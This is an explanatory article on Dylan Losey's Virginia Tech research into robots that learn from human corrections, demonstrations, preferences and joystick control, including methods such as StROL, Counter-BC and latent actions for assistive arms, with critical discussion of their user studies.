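# Dylan Losey's research at Virginia Tech on robots that learn from people

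## From physical corrections to a lab at Virginia Tech

Dylan Losey is a mechanical engineer at Virginia Tech who studies how robots can learn tasks from the people who use them. Since 2020 he has directed the university's Collaborative Robotics Lab, or Collab, which develops learning and control algorithms for robots that work alongside people. Most of these robots are arms, and much of the work is aimed at assistive uses, such as helping an adult with a motor impairment eat dinner. The people who teach these robots are rarely roboticists. They give few examples, make mistakes in them, and often cannot tell what the robot has learned.

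What the robot has to acquire is a policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. In recent work the policy is usually a neural network, whose adjustable weights determine which action comes out. Imitation learning means learning a policy from examples that a person provides. In its simplest version, behavior cloning, the robot records the person's action in each situation and adjusts the weights until the policy reproduces those actions as closely as it can. Losey (2025), in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, a review of the lab's first five years, writes the quantity to minimize as

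$$L(\theta)=\sum_{(x,u)\in D}\|u-\pi_\theta(x)\|^2,$$

where $x$ is a situation, $u$ is the person's action in it, $D$ is the set of recorded examples, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$.

The lab grew out of research that took a less direct approach, in which the robot estimated what the person wanted and then planned its own actions accordingly.

### A push as evidence

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) starts with a robot arm moving a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. (Andrea Bajcsy and Anca Dragan worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and Losey and Marcia O'Malley at Rice University.) The arm holds the mug so high that it would break if it slipped, so a person pushes the arm down. Robots that share space with people commonly handle a push with impedance control, which makes the arm act like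 a spring attached to its planned path, giving way under the hand and returning when the hand lets go. This keeps the person safe, but the mug goes back up, so the person has to keep pushing until the task ends. Bajcsy and colleagues argue that a deliberate push is evidence that something was wrong with the plan, and therefore with the score that produced it.

That score, the objective, measures how well a motion matches what the person wants. Papers call it a reward function, or a cost function when lower is better. In this method the objective is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of the motion or scene that may matter to the person, such as the mug's height above the table or its distance from someone's body. The designers supply the list of features, and the robot has to find the weights, which only the person knows.

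A correction is a push that changes part of the robot's motion. Losey's later work also uses demonstrations, in which the person shows the whole task, and preferences, in which the person chooses between motions. A correction takes less work than a demonstration, but it is a momentary force at one point on the path, so the robot must infer from it what the rest of the motion should look like.

In principle there is an exact way to do this. The weights are a hidden quantity, each push is an observation of that quantity, and the robot could keep a probability for every possible setting of the weights. To connect pushes with weights, Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people are roughly rational: the likelihood of a push grows exponentially with the value of what it leads to, as judged by the person's true weights. The full calculation is far too slow for a moving arm, though. So the robot keeps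 only its single best estimate of the weights and plans one path from start to goal. When someone pushes, it bends that path smoothly around the point of contact while holding the two ends fixed, a technique from Losey and O'Malley's own earlier work. It takes the bent path as the motion the person wanted, compares it with the plan, and updates the weights:

new weights = old weights − step size × (features of the corrected motion − features of the planned motion)

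This is the form for costs. The paper prints a plus sign because it derives the rule for rewards.

In an example with invented numbers, the weight on cup height starts at 0, so height makes no difference to the plan. A person's push lowers the height feature, summed along the path, from 6 to 4. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (4 − 6) = 0.2. Height now counts against a path, so the robot replans and carries the cup lower for the rest of the task without the person touching it. If the new plan has a summed height of 5 and the person pushes it down to 4, the weight rises to 0.3. An upward push would reduce the weight.

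The rule looks like a rule of thumb, but Bajcsy and colleagues derive it from the probabilistic model. In the reward form, the best estimate of the weights after a series of pushes is the $\theta$ that maximizes

$$\theta\cdot\sum_t\big(\Phi(\xi_H^t)-\Phi(\xi_R^t)\big)-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2.$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the features of a path, $\xi_H^t$ is the corrected path at time $t$, $\xi_R^t$ is the planned one, and $\theta_0$ is the initial guess of the weights. The first term favors weights under which the corrected paths score much better than the planned ones. The second penalizes moving far from the initial guess. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule, with $\alpha$ as the step size, so a large step size means little trust in the initial guess. Maximum margin planning and coactive learning already used similar updates to improve the robot's next attempt at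 a task, whereas this method changes the attempt in progress.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a journal article that joins the 2017 work with its 2018 sequel, compares learning weights with simply following the bent path. In the simulation, a person wanted a cup kept away from a laptop. The robot that only bent its path made local changes that slowly added up. The robot that learned weights replanned the whole path after each correction, and after four corrections it avoided the laptop unaided. The shortcuts that make the learning fast reduced performance only slightly. On a problem small enough for a much fuller calculation, normalized regret (the shortfall from the best possible score) was 0.55 with that calculation and 0.62 with the fast method.

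### The 2017 experiment

Ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, tried the method on a JACO2, a seven-jointed arm made by Kinova. In each of three tasks, the arm carried a cup but started with a wrong objective that made it tilt the cup, lift it too high, or move it over a laptop. Each participant attempted each task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that used only impedance control, and the researchers balanced the order. Because the researchers could not observe a participant's own weights, they chose the target objective and showed participants the desired motion beforehand.

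Learning reduced the force that people applied ($F(1,116)=86.29$), the time they spent in contact with the arm ($F(1,116)=75.52$) and the motion's distance from the target ($F(1,116)=21.85$), all with $p<0.0001$. Ratings on seven-point scales also improved, with the average rising from 1.70 to 5.10 for how well the robot understood the person and from 1.80 to 4.80 for collaboration. The reductions in effort and time are more informative than these ratings because the comparison robot could not learn, so a low score for understanding was close to guaranteed.

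Participants did not find the learning robot's responses easier to anticipate. They rated it 4.70 on this question and the impedance robot 4.90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They could change the learning robot's objective but couldn't see what they had changed it to, and one participant said that after a hard push the robot "would seem to fall into another mode".

The tasks also made it easy for the robot to infer what a push meant, because each objective contained only velocity and one other feature, and the robot had to learn a single weight.

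### One feature at a time

With more features, a push can change weights the person didn't mean to change. A seven-jointed arm is hard to push precisely, so someone trying to lower a cup may also tilt it. Suppose the push that lowers the height feature from 6 to 4 also raises a tilt feature from 1 to 2, and that the tilt weight was already correct at 0.3. The rule above raises the height weight to 0.2, as intended, but it also cuts the tilt weight to 0.2. The robot then does less to prevent spills in its next plan, and the person has to push again to fix this.

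In 2018 the same four researchers published *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, which proposed that after each push the robot update only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In the example, that feature is height, so the tilt weight stays at 0.3. The person can still adjust tilt with a later push. The reasoning is that someone who wants to change one weight should push the motion in the direction the best path would shift if that weight changed. Computing this direction for every weight takes too long during a task, so the method assumes that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The feature that changed most then indicates the intended weight, provided all the features share a common scale.

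Losey and colleagues tested the restriction on a simulated person who tended to accidentally pull the cup toward their body. That person had to correct the robot at 5.24 timesteps on average when it updated every weight, and at 3.56 when it updated one. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the robot behaved identically under both rules.

The results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, taught the JACO2 arm under both rules. In one task only the cup's height was wrong, and in the other both its height and its angle were wrong. When both were wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the learned weights closer to the target ($p<0.0001$). When only height was wrong, the one-feature rule preserved the cup's angle but learned the height less accurately ($p<0.001$), probably because the robot ignored the height correction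 whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it. Across both tasks, the one-feature rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo its mistakes. The time they spent pushing and the force they used did not differ significantly. The researchers had explained both rules, so participants knew which one they were working with, and this may account for some of the difference in their ratings.

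Losey and colleagues conclude that the restriction helps when there are several things to teach, but its value for simple corrections is unclear. Both versions depend on someone giving the robot the right list of features, and the studies never used more than three features. Neither version can learn preferences about the timing of a motion. Later methods from Losey's lab drop the fixed list and combine corrections with other kinds of feedback.

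### Losey and the lab

Losey earned his bachelor's degree at Vanderbilt University in 2014 and his doctorate at Rice in 2018, according to his faculty profile (Virginia Tech, *Dylan Losey*). He was a visiting scholar at Berkeley in 2017, the year of the first corrections paper. As a postdoc at Stanford in 2019 and 2020, he worked on letting people steer a many-jointed arm with a simple joystick. He joined Virginia Tech in 2020. When the university's center for human-computer interaction introduced him as a new member the next year, he was already describing his research as both how robots learn from people and how they "reveal that learning back to the people around them" (CHCI, 2021). He is now an associate professor, and in 2026 the university gave him a fellowship for mid-career faculty (Virginia Tech, *Dylan Losey named John R. Jones III Faculty Fellow*, 2026).

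The Collaborative Robotics Lab's *People* page lists five doctoral students (Benjamin Christie, Robert Ramirez Sanchez, Yinlong Dai, Mohammad Bararjanianbahnamiri and Jaewoo Cho), three master's students and seven undergraduates. The first doctoral students to leave were Ananth Jonnavittula and Soheil Habibian, who both arrived in 2020 and left in 2024. Habibian went to Apple and Jonnavittula to a company called Foundation. Shaunak Mehta left for Fujitsu in 2025. In 2026, Sagar Parekh also went to Fujitsu, and Shahabedin Sagheb went to Boeing. Heramb Nemlekar, the lab's only former postdoc, stayed from 2024 to 2025 and became an assistant professor at California State University, Northridge.

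The 2017 paper acknowledges the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. NSF has been a main source of Losey's funding at Virginia Tech. He holds one of its CAREER awards for early-career faculty, and Virginia Tech's *February 2024 Grants and Awards* (2024) lists the anticipated total as $687,424. In a poster abstract with the same title as the award, *Closing the Loop Between Learning and Communication for Assistive Robot Arms*, he describes a project to make robots learn robustly from people and communicate what they have learned in a form that suits each user. The project treats both processes as parts of one mathematical system in which person and robot adapt to each other. The award also funds teaching in which deaf and blind high school students will build interfaces that communicate with assistive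 arms.

NSF's public repository lists six papers under another NSF grant, number 2129201. Their subjects range from learning through physical interaction to an inflatable display that wraps around a robot arm. The US Army's engineering research and development center provides part of Christie's funding.

### Three ways of looking at learning

By 2025 the lab had published on feedback, joysticks, drones, haptic displays and a shape-changing spoon for assisted feeding. Losey's review groups the learning research under three headings.

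*Learning as control* treats the learning process itself as a dynamical system, the kind of object that control engineers analyze when they ask whether a machine will settle down or veer off. The policy's weights are the state of the system, the person's examples are its inputs, and the learning rule determines how the state moves. The 2017 method already fits this description, with pushes as the inputs and the objective's weights as the state. What matters is whether the weights settle where the person meant them to. If $e$ is the gap between the current weights and the correct ones, a training step of size $\alpha$ along the gradient $\nabla L$ shrinks the gap whenever

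$$\alpha\|\nabla L\|^2 < 2\,e\cdot\nabla L.$$

The step must move toward the correct weights without overshooting them. Nobody knows the correct weights in advance, so a robot cannot check this condition as it learns. Instead, Losey designs training methods that should meet the condition for a wide range of imperfect human examples. The same analysis applies to covariate shift, a robot's drift into situations that its training examples did not cover. Here the designer wants small departures from familiar situations to die out before they grow.

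Under *learning as representation*, the lab compresses one partner's behavior into a form the other can use, usually a latent space, which is a small set of learned numbers that represents something more complicated. A latent space for a robot arm's joint motions lets a person control the whole arm with a joystick. This is useful in shared autonomy, where the robot combines the person's commands with its own assistance. A latent space can also summarize a person's habits for the robot, such as whether a driver is aggressive or defensive. A robot that can predict someone's next action from those numbers can also plan its own motion to change that action, which the lab calls influence.

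*Learning as communication* focuses on the human teacher. A person who knows which part of a task the robot is unsure about can concentrate on teaching that part, but an ordinary user cannot interpret a neural network's weights. The lab therefore looks for signals that make people's teaching depend as strongly as possible on what the robot has learned so far. Examples include a vibration, a change of pressure under the hand or an exaggerated movement. Participants in the 2017 study had no such signal, and the learning robot seemed no more predictable to them than the one that could not learn.

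## Learning from varied and imperfect human feedback

The correction methods of 2017 and 2018 learned only from pushes, and they learned only how much each feature on a fixed list mattered. Someone teaching a factory robot to attach chair legs would probably want to show it the whole job once, then correct the angle at which it holds a leg, and later say which of two attempts was better. The person would also make some mistakes. Losey's lab published a method for combining kinds of feedback in 2022 and turned to mistaken feedback in 2023.

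### Feedback as a choice among alternatives

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) treat teaching a robot as choosing one option over nearby alternatives. The robot should therefore learn an objective that scores the person's choice above those alternatives. The objective is a neural network that computes a score from the positions of the robot and the objects around it, so nobody has to list features beforehand.

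The alternatives depend on the type of feedback. For a demonstration, the robot generates smooth random distortions of the path it was shown and treats them as options the person passed up. For a correction, the robot learns to score the corrected stretch of motion above both its original version and distortions of the corrected one. A preference carries less information because the person has compared only two paths, so the robot learns only from that pair.

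All of these comparisons go into the same formula. If $R$ is the total score along a path, the network's probability that the person prefers path $\xi$ to path $\xi'$ is

$$P(\xi\succ\xi')=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{e^{R(\xi)}+e^{R(\xi')}}.$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, summed over every comparison. If the network gives the person's path a score of 1 and the alternative a score of 2, it assigns the person's choice a probability of 0.27, for a loss of 1.31. If training swaps the scores, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

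Mehta and Losey train three such networks on the same comparisons, each from a different random start. The robot is uncertain where the networks' predictions differ. It can then ask the person to choose between two paths for which each network makes a confident prediction but the predictions conflict, so either answer is informative. With 500 simulated people, the robot learned more from these questions than from questions about random pairs. To turn the learned objective into motion, the robot searches directly for the path with the highest average score. Many earlier methods used trial and error at this stage, which is slow and could be dangerous with a person's hands on the arm.

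Fifteen people tried the method on a Franka Emika arm. Five taught the arm to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep its distance from the person, and five to scoop with a cup and pour. Each participant taught their task to four learning methods, giving each one six inputs. The unified method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. It ended with lower regret than two of the comparison methods on every task, but beat behavior cloning only at keeping away from the person.

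Participants rated the unified method the best learner of the four, but they did not clearly prefer it to behavior cloning for future use ($p=0.353$). Their answers about whether they liked giving several types of feedback hardly differed between methods ($F(3,42)=0.225$). The researchers had also fixed the mix of inputs in advance. The better evidence for mixing feedback types comes from simulation, where the method learned more from two inputs of each type than from six inputs of one type or three inputs from each of two types.

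Mehta and Losey's method doesn't use a list of features. Rival methods did at least as well when they were given every relevant feature, but usually did worse when one was missing. One rival, which learned from demonstrations and preferences, was given only two of the three features that mattered. It got worse as simulated people answered more of its questions, because it treated every answer as information about those two.

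The unified method still assumes that a person's input is, on average, better than the alternatives. Mehta and Losey give the example of a teacher who can't reach across the table, so every demonstration stops short of the goal and the robot learns to stop short too. They suggest that the same person's preferences might reveal the problem, since someone can recognize a good reach without being able to perform it. They leave this for later work.

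### Learning rules that tolerate bad pushes

*StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023), short for Stabilized and Robust Online Learning, returns to the 2017 setting, in which a person pushes the arm and the robot immediately revises its objective. It addresses pushes that are too hard or slightly misdirected. If a person overcorrects, the robot can alternate between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it without ever settling on what the person wants.

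The analysis uses the condition behind Losey's "learning as control", which in this setting is $a|g|^2-2e\cdot g<0$. Here $e$ is the correct weights minus the current ones, $g$ is the learning rule's proposed change, and $a$ is the step size.

With a single weight, $e=1$ and $a=0.5$, a push that produces $g=1$ gives $0.5-2=-1.5$. The error falls to 0.5, and if later pushes also meet the condition, learning converges. A misleading push with $g=-0.2$ gives $0.02+0.4=0.42$, and the error grows to 1.1. A push in the right direction can also increase the error. With $g=5$, the result is 2.5 because the weight moves past the correct value and ends up 1.5 away on the other side. In this example, any $g$ between 0 and 4 reduces the error.

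Because $e$ is unknown to the robot, StROL corrects $g$ before the robot interacts with anyone. The designer supplies a prior over the objectives people are likely to have and a rough model of how people push. The training program draws objectives from the prior, simulates noisy pushes toward them, and trains a neural network to add a correction to $g$ so that as many simulated pushes as possible meet the condition.

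Mehta and colleagues limit the correction to the size of the original update. In the example above, the correction could at most cancel the misleading push, though with several weights it can also turn an update in a better direction. Without a limit, the correction could override the person's feedback and make it impossible to teach the robot anything the prior had left out.

In simulation, StROL lost its advantage when the prior was wrong, but it did not do detectably worse than the alternatives. When 100 simulated people taught a robot arm objectives that the prior did not cover, StROL's regret was not significantly different from that of the plain update rule, the one-feature rule of 2018, or a rule that ignores unexplained pushes ($p$ between 0.30 and 0.40).

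Twelve people then taught a Franka arm three tasks by pushing it as it carried a cup past a plate and a pitcher. With StROL, they spent less time correcting the robot ($F(2,22)=5.602$, $p<0.05$) and the final motion had lower regret than with the one-feature rule or the rule that ignores unexplained pushes. Participants also found StROL more intuitive, and some gave up on the other two methods after a few corrections. But the prior contained only three or four likely objectives, including two of the three tasks, so StROL started with substantial information about what people would teach. The third task was outside the prior, but the main comparison averages over all three tasks, so it provides little evidence of how well StROL handles tasks the prior doesn't include.

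### Staying close to the examples

Covariate shift occurs when a robot encounters situations unlike those in its training data, where one bad action can lead to worse ones. The usual remedies change the data, for instance by disturbing the teacher during demonstrations so that the demonstrations also show how to recover. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the training loss so that the policy tends to return to familiar situations.

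Near each recorded example, they approximate how the robot's error changes over time:

$$\dot e_x=A_1e_x+A_2e_y.$$

In a game of air hockey, $e_x$ is how far the paddle is from its position in the example, and $e_y$ is how much the puck's motion differs from that in the example. $A_1$ determines whether the paddle's error shrinks to zero. It does if every eigenvalue of $A_1$ has a negative real part, which in one dimension means that $A_1$ is negative. $A_2$ determines how strongly a difference in the puck's motion affects the paddle's error. Stable-BC adds penalties for an unstable $A_1$ and a large $A_2$ to the ordinary behavior cloning loss.

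A robot trained only for stability would play poorly, because the surest way to make $A_2$ zero is to ignore the puck. The designer therefore has to choose how much weight to give the penalties relative to copying the teacher. The guarantee is also local. Because the robot has no model of how the puck behaves, the guarantee covers only the paddle's error and assumes that the puck's motion stays within some distance of what the examples contained.

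In the experiment, ten people each steered a robot arm through about two and a half minutes of air hockey. The researchers trained separate policies on each person's data and counted consecutive successful hits, up to 25. Stable-BC made more hits than behavior cloning when trained on 15, 60 or 120 seconds of play. With 20 minutes of data pooled from all ten people, the two methods performed about equally well, although Stable-BC still moved the arm more smoothly. Stable-BC performed almost as well with two minutes of data as with 20, so its main benefit is that an ordinary person has to provide less data.

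### What the teacher meant to show

Stable-BC pulls the robot toward the teacher's examples, which makes sense only if those examples are right. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) let the robot edit them. Their method, Counter-BC, gives each demonstrated action a set of counterfactual actions, which are all those within a radius $\Delta$ that the teacher might have intended. The training loss rewards the policy for being confident about an action in each set, even if it isn't the one the teacher took.

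This is useful because neural networks tend to give similar outputs in similar situations. Suppose a teacher facing nearly the same puck three times moves the paddle at speeds of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. Behavior cloning trains a flexible enough network to reproduce all three speeds, as if the tiny differences between the situations explained them. With a radius of 0.3, any speed from 0.6 to 0.7 lies within all three sets, so a single speed is consistent with all three of the teacher's actions.

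Counter-BC is ordinary behavior cloning when the radius is zero, but with an infinite radius the data have no effect, and any policy that always acts confidently is as good as any other. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5 when actions have a maximum size of 1, with larger values for clumsier teachers. The designer has to guess the radius, and one much larger than the teacher's actual errors can make the robot perform worse than it would with plain behavior cloning. Training also takes about five times as long.

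Twenty Virginia Tech students taught a Franka arm to play air hockey, each giving two minutes of demonstrations that included misses and off-center hits. The researchers pooled the data and trained policies on samples equivalent to 10 to 160 seconds of play. Over 50 rounds of training and testing, Counter-BC hit the puck more often than behavior cloning and two variants designed for noisy teachers (all $p<0.001$). On Robomimic, a standard dataset in which six operators of differing skill move a can with a robot arm, it outperformed behavior cloning by 21% and the strongest alternative by 11%.

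All of this assumes that the demonstrations express one consistent policy. The air hockey study was a weak test of that assumption because all twenty people, though they differed in timing and skill, were trying to hit the same puck to the other side of the table.

A mobile robot driving toward an obstacle is a harder case. If some demonstrations pass on the left and others on the right, Sagheb and Losey expect Counter-BC to settle on one side. That may be acceptable, but the definition of the counterfactual set also allows the robot to learn to drive straight at the obstacle. If one teacher steers 0.3 to the left and another 0.3 to the right, then with the radius of 0.4 used in most of the experiments, driving straight ahead counts as something both teachers might have meant. And if two teachers want different tasks done, the method is likely to learn one and not the other. Sagheb and Losey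 propose separating the data by intention first, which requires knowing what each teacher intended.

Mistakes that teachers share are also a problem. The simulated teachers in these experiments made errors that averaged out to zero. But if twenty people all stop short of the far side of the table, their demonstrations show a simple, consistent policy, and nothing in the data indicates that it is wrong.

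### Drawings, markers and edited scenes

Another way to deal with poor demonstrations is to make good ones easier to give. By 2025, according to Losey, his lab's robots could learn from inputs that included drawings, videos and spoken or written language. When learning from a video, the robot first copies the person's movement. This fails because its body is different, so it tries variations until the objects move as they did in the video.

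*L2D2* (Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2025) lets people teach a robot arm by drawing. On a tablet, the user sketches the path the arm should take over a photograph of the arm and its workspace, then labels it. Guiding a real arm means handling hardware and putting the objects back after every example, whereas one photograph can be used for many drawings. A sketch doesn't show depth or how the objects will respond, so the system has to convert it into a three-dimensional motion before the robot can learn from it. In the user study, people preferred drawing to moving the arm, and they provided more demonstrations with less time and effort.

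A drawing still conveys only what the robot should do. A robot learning from camera images also has to work out which parts of the image mattered to the teacher, and with few examples it can easily pick the wrong ones. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) have the teacher place physical markers on the important objects, such as a cup and a coffee maker, and explain the task in words while demonstrating it. The robot uses these hints to learn which features of the image the action depends on. It needs the hints only during training, so the markers can come off afterward. Placing markers takes time that a teacher could spend on more demonstrations, so the researchers gave people equal teaching time with each method. The robots that received the hints still performed the task better.

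Researchers outside Losey's lab have also looked beyond the push itself in two papers. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) at Yale studied the moments before a person steps in, using 876 corrections from 120 people. Like Mehta and Losey, they turned each correction into comparisons. They also added comparisons among the robot's earlier states, on the theory that its behavior looked worse and worse until the person intervened. What people changed was most useful for inferring their goal, while the timing of the intervention was more useful for predicting future corrections. Combining the two worked well on both problems, including for people whose data the system had not seen.

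*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, by Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) at the University of Illinois, addresses the ambiguity that the one-feature rule tried to reduce. Dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the cup next to the laptop. In their system, the person moves the laptop instead and the robot's motion stays fixed, so the correction has only one explanation. When the two objects were side by side, none of their models learned from robot corrections that the laptop was what mattered, but one learned it from scene edits. The researchers generated the edits themselves and have not yet run a user study, so it is unknown whether ordinary people would choose to teach this way. Their system extends Feature Expansive Reward Learning, a 2021 method by Andreea Bobu and colleagues in which people teach a robot new features by moving its arm.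 Ngui and colleagues cite the 2017 method, StROL and the unified method as work that treats feedback only as a displacement of the robot.

### The person and the pretrained model

All of these methods are designed for a robot that has to learn its task from the person in front of it. A robot that uses a large model pretrained on enough text, images or robot data may be able to wipe a plate without being taught. Losey has argued that, alongside the algorithm, "the human is equally important" in robot learning. His lab's work with pretrained models provides some evidence both for and against the need for human teaching.

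Dai, Christie and colleagues (2026), in *Language Movement Primitives*, use vision-language models, which take in images and text, to control an arm without any demonstrations. Such models can reason that wiping a plate requires a sponge, but they are poor at specifying the motion. The researchers therefore have the model fill in the settings of a dynamic movement primitive, a standard formula for a smooth movement. Along each axis, the position $\xi$ follows

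$$T^2\ddot\xi=\alpha\big(\beta(g-\xi)-T\dot\xi\big)+f.$$

The first part acts like a damped spring that pulls the hand to the goal $g$ over a time set by $T$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ controlling the strength of the pull. The second part, $f$, bends the path using a weighted sum of bumps spread over the movement, so raising an early weight on the vertical axis lifts the hand early. Because $f$ fades out at the end, the hand reaches the goal whatever weights the model sets.

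Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model breaks the instruction into steps, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chooses the weights for each step. If a step fails, a person can say what went wrong ("too high, you missed the sponge"), and the robot tries again from the same starting point, up to three times.

The researchers ran 31 tabletop tasks five times each.

| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Language Movement Primitives, with spoken or written feedback | 65% |
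| Language Movement Primitives, first attempt | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 writing code for the path | 35% |
| π0.5, a pretrained robot model, after fine-tuning | 28% |

The fair comparison is between 54% and 35%, since the other systems didn't get feedback and retries. The 28% is weaker evidence against large robot models than it may seem. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on only five demonstrations per task, and it had to work from camera images, whereas their own system received a list of objects with measured positions. The researchers' system also never managed to draw a circle or a five-pointed star, while the path-writing version of GPT-5.2 drew both every time.

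These results favor pretrained models in one respect, because the system needs no teaching for more than half of its successes, and stronger models can replace the current ones as they appear. The person's comments added 11 percentage points. Removing the step that breaks up the task had a larger effect, lowering first-attempt success from 54% to 24%. On this evidence, the person matters, but it is hard to defend the claim that they matter equally.

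More than half of the 11-point gain came from the four tasks that put obstacles in the robot's way, where feedback raised the average success rate from 35% to 80%. A person watching the arm can see when it is about to knock something over, which the model often failed to predict. One person gave all the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how well untrained users would do.

Flaws in human teaching also affect large robot models. Dai and colleagues found that π0.5 confused objects that had regularly appeared together in its training examples, a kind of mistake that CIVIL's markers are meant to prevent. Such models are also trained on demonstrations from many operators of uneven skill, which Sagheb and Losey give as a reason for developing Counter-BC. They have so far tested it on small networks, mostly with a few inputs and simple actions. Nobody has yet shown that it would improve a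 model of π0.5's size. Counter-BC assumes that all the demonstrations share a single purpose, but the training data for such a model contain many tasks, so someone would first have to sort them.

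## Sharing control of assistive robot arms

Pushing a robot arm or guiding it through a task takes strength and reach that many people who need an assistive arm do not have. They usually steer the arm with a joystick, which has two axes, while the arm has six or seven joints. Commercial arms therefore split their movements into modes. In one mode the joystick moves the hand forward and sideways, in another it raises and turns the hand, and in a third the joystick tilts it. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of getting a bite of tofu, which takes four mode changes if nothing goes wrong. The person moves the fork over the tofu, changes mode to tilt it for cutting, changes mode to lower it, changes back to straighten it, and changes again to stab the tofu.

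In a survey, people with physical disabilities preferred partial automation for eating because it lets them express their own preferences, even though a fully automatic arm would not need the joystick. Losey's work on assistive arms has therefore focused on shared autonomy.

### Latent actions

This work began at Stanford. In *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* (2019), Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues let each joystick axis drive a coordinated movement, which they call a latent action. When the arm holds a glass, one axis might move it across the table while keeping it level, and the other might tilt it to pour.

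Someone first records the arm doing related tasks, for example by guiding it by hand. Each moment of the recording contains a situation $s$ and the arm's action $a$, meaning the speed of every joint. A neural network called the encoder, $\psi$, compresses the action into a latent space with as many numbers as the joystick has axes. A second network, the decoder $\phi$, rebuilds the full action from those numbers and the situation. Training adjusts both networks to minimize the reconstruction error,

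$$\sum_{(s,a)}\|a-\phi(\psi(s,a),s)\|^2.$$

Two numbers cannot describe every combination of seven joint speeds, so the error becomes small only if the networks find the few movements that account for most of the recordings. After training, the joystick replaces the encoder, and the decoder turns the joystick's two readings into joint speeds.

The decoder needs information about the situation because the same command should do different things at different times. Pressing down on the joystick can mean "pour" when the arm holds a glass, but not when the gripper is empty. In one simulation, a five-jointed arm had to follow a wave using a single input. Decoders that received the arm's position had less than 4% of the reconstruction error of principal component analysis, a standard linear method of compressing data. Decoders without it were hardly better than the linear method.

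In the main user study, eleven non-disabled people from the Stanford community made a mock apple pie by pouring ingredients into a bowl, disposing of the containers and stirring. They used either one joystick with latent actions, trained on less than seven minutes of demonstrations, or two joysticks that controlled the hand directly, with a button to switch modes. With latent actions they finished sooner ($t(10)=-6.9$) and used the joystick less ($t(10)=-5.1$, both $p<0.001$). They also found the task easier, but they did not clearly prefer latent actions, and some said they enjoyed the greater freedom of direct control. One participant using latent actions accidentally turned the arm upside down while trying to pour flour and could not get it back, because the decoder had been trained on no examples near that position.

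Small joystick errors can also carry the fork away from the food. The 2021 article by Losey and colleagues adds assistance toward a list of known goals, such as the plates on the table. The robot keeps a probability $b(g)$ for each goal $g$, updates it from the person's inputs, and moves the arm by

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_H+\alpha\sum_g b(g)\,(g-s),$$

where $a_H$ is the person's decoded command and $\alpha$ is the robot's share of control. Ten non-disabled Stanford students cut tofu and assembled a dessert. They were fastest with latent actions and assistance together, compared with having only one of them or neither. The assistance created a problem of its own in simulation, where people who changed their minds could not escape a goal once the robot was confident about it. The researchers fixed this by training the decoder to keep a wider variety of movements available.

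Two disabled men, aged 28 and 42, then tried the combined system. Both needed help with eating and had used assistive arms for two or three years. Because of the pandemic, they controlled the Stanford arm from home, watching it on video. They tried the new system and direct control in opposite orders. The dessert took each of them more than five minutes with direct control and less than two with the new system. One found the joystick directions confusing for the first minute or two but said he "would definitely use it". Video delay and poor depth perception may have affected the times. The test also changed the joystick mapping and added assistance at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

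Recording demonstrations often requires a caregiver, and one purpose of an assistive arm is to make its user less dependent on caregivers. In *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations*, Mehta, Parekh and Losey (2021) have the robot generate its own examples in a simulated room. The robot earns a reward for staying near objects and for putting them into arrangements unlike those it has recently produced. If it has just closed a drawer, opening the drawer earns more than leaving it shut. The encoder and decoder are then trained on these movements.

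Ten non-disabled volunteers used the resulting controls to clear clutter from a table and pour from a container into a bowl. They finished faster than with direct control ($p<0.01$), but their ratings of the two methods did not differ significantly. The robot had also learned to push things off the table, which earned a high reward because it changed their arrangement so much. In another test, it learned to reach only two of three cups until the researchers added human demonstrations. The reward gets the robot to interact with objects but does not reflect what people want done with them.

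### Tasks that people repeat

Assistance toward a list of known goals makes things worse when the person wants something that is not on the list. *SARI* (Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction) by Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) works without such a list. (An early version appeared in 2021 and the journal version in 2024.) It relies on people repeating the tasks that matter to them. The first few times someone opens the fridge, they steer the whole way while the robot records the arm's positions and their commands.

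After training on these recordings, an encoder turns the person's joystick inputs so far into a guess about the task, which takes the form of a point in a latent space. A policy uses that guess to predict what the person would do next. A third network, the discriminator, estimates how closely the current behavior resembles the recordings. It learns this by comparing them with randomly distorted copies. Its output, $\beta$, determines how much of the motion comes from the robot:

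$$a=\beta\,a_R+(1-\beta)\,a_H.$$

$\beta$ rises in a familiar task, so the robot takes over much of the motion, and falls toward zero in an unfamiliar one, which gives the person full control. The encoder receives only the person's inputs. If the robot's own movement toward the fridge also counted as evidence, the robot would become more certain that the fridge was the goal just by moving toward it.

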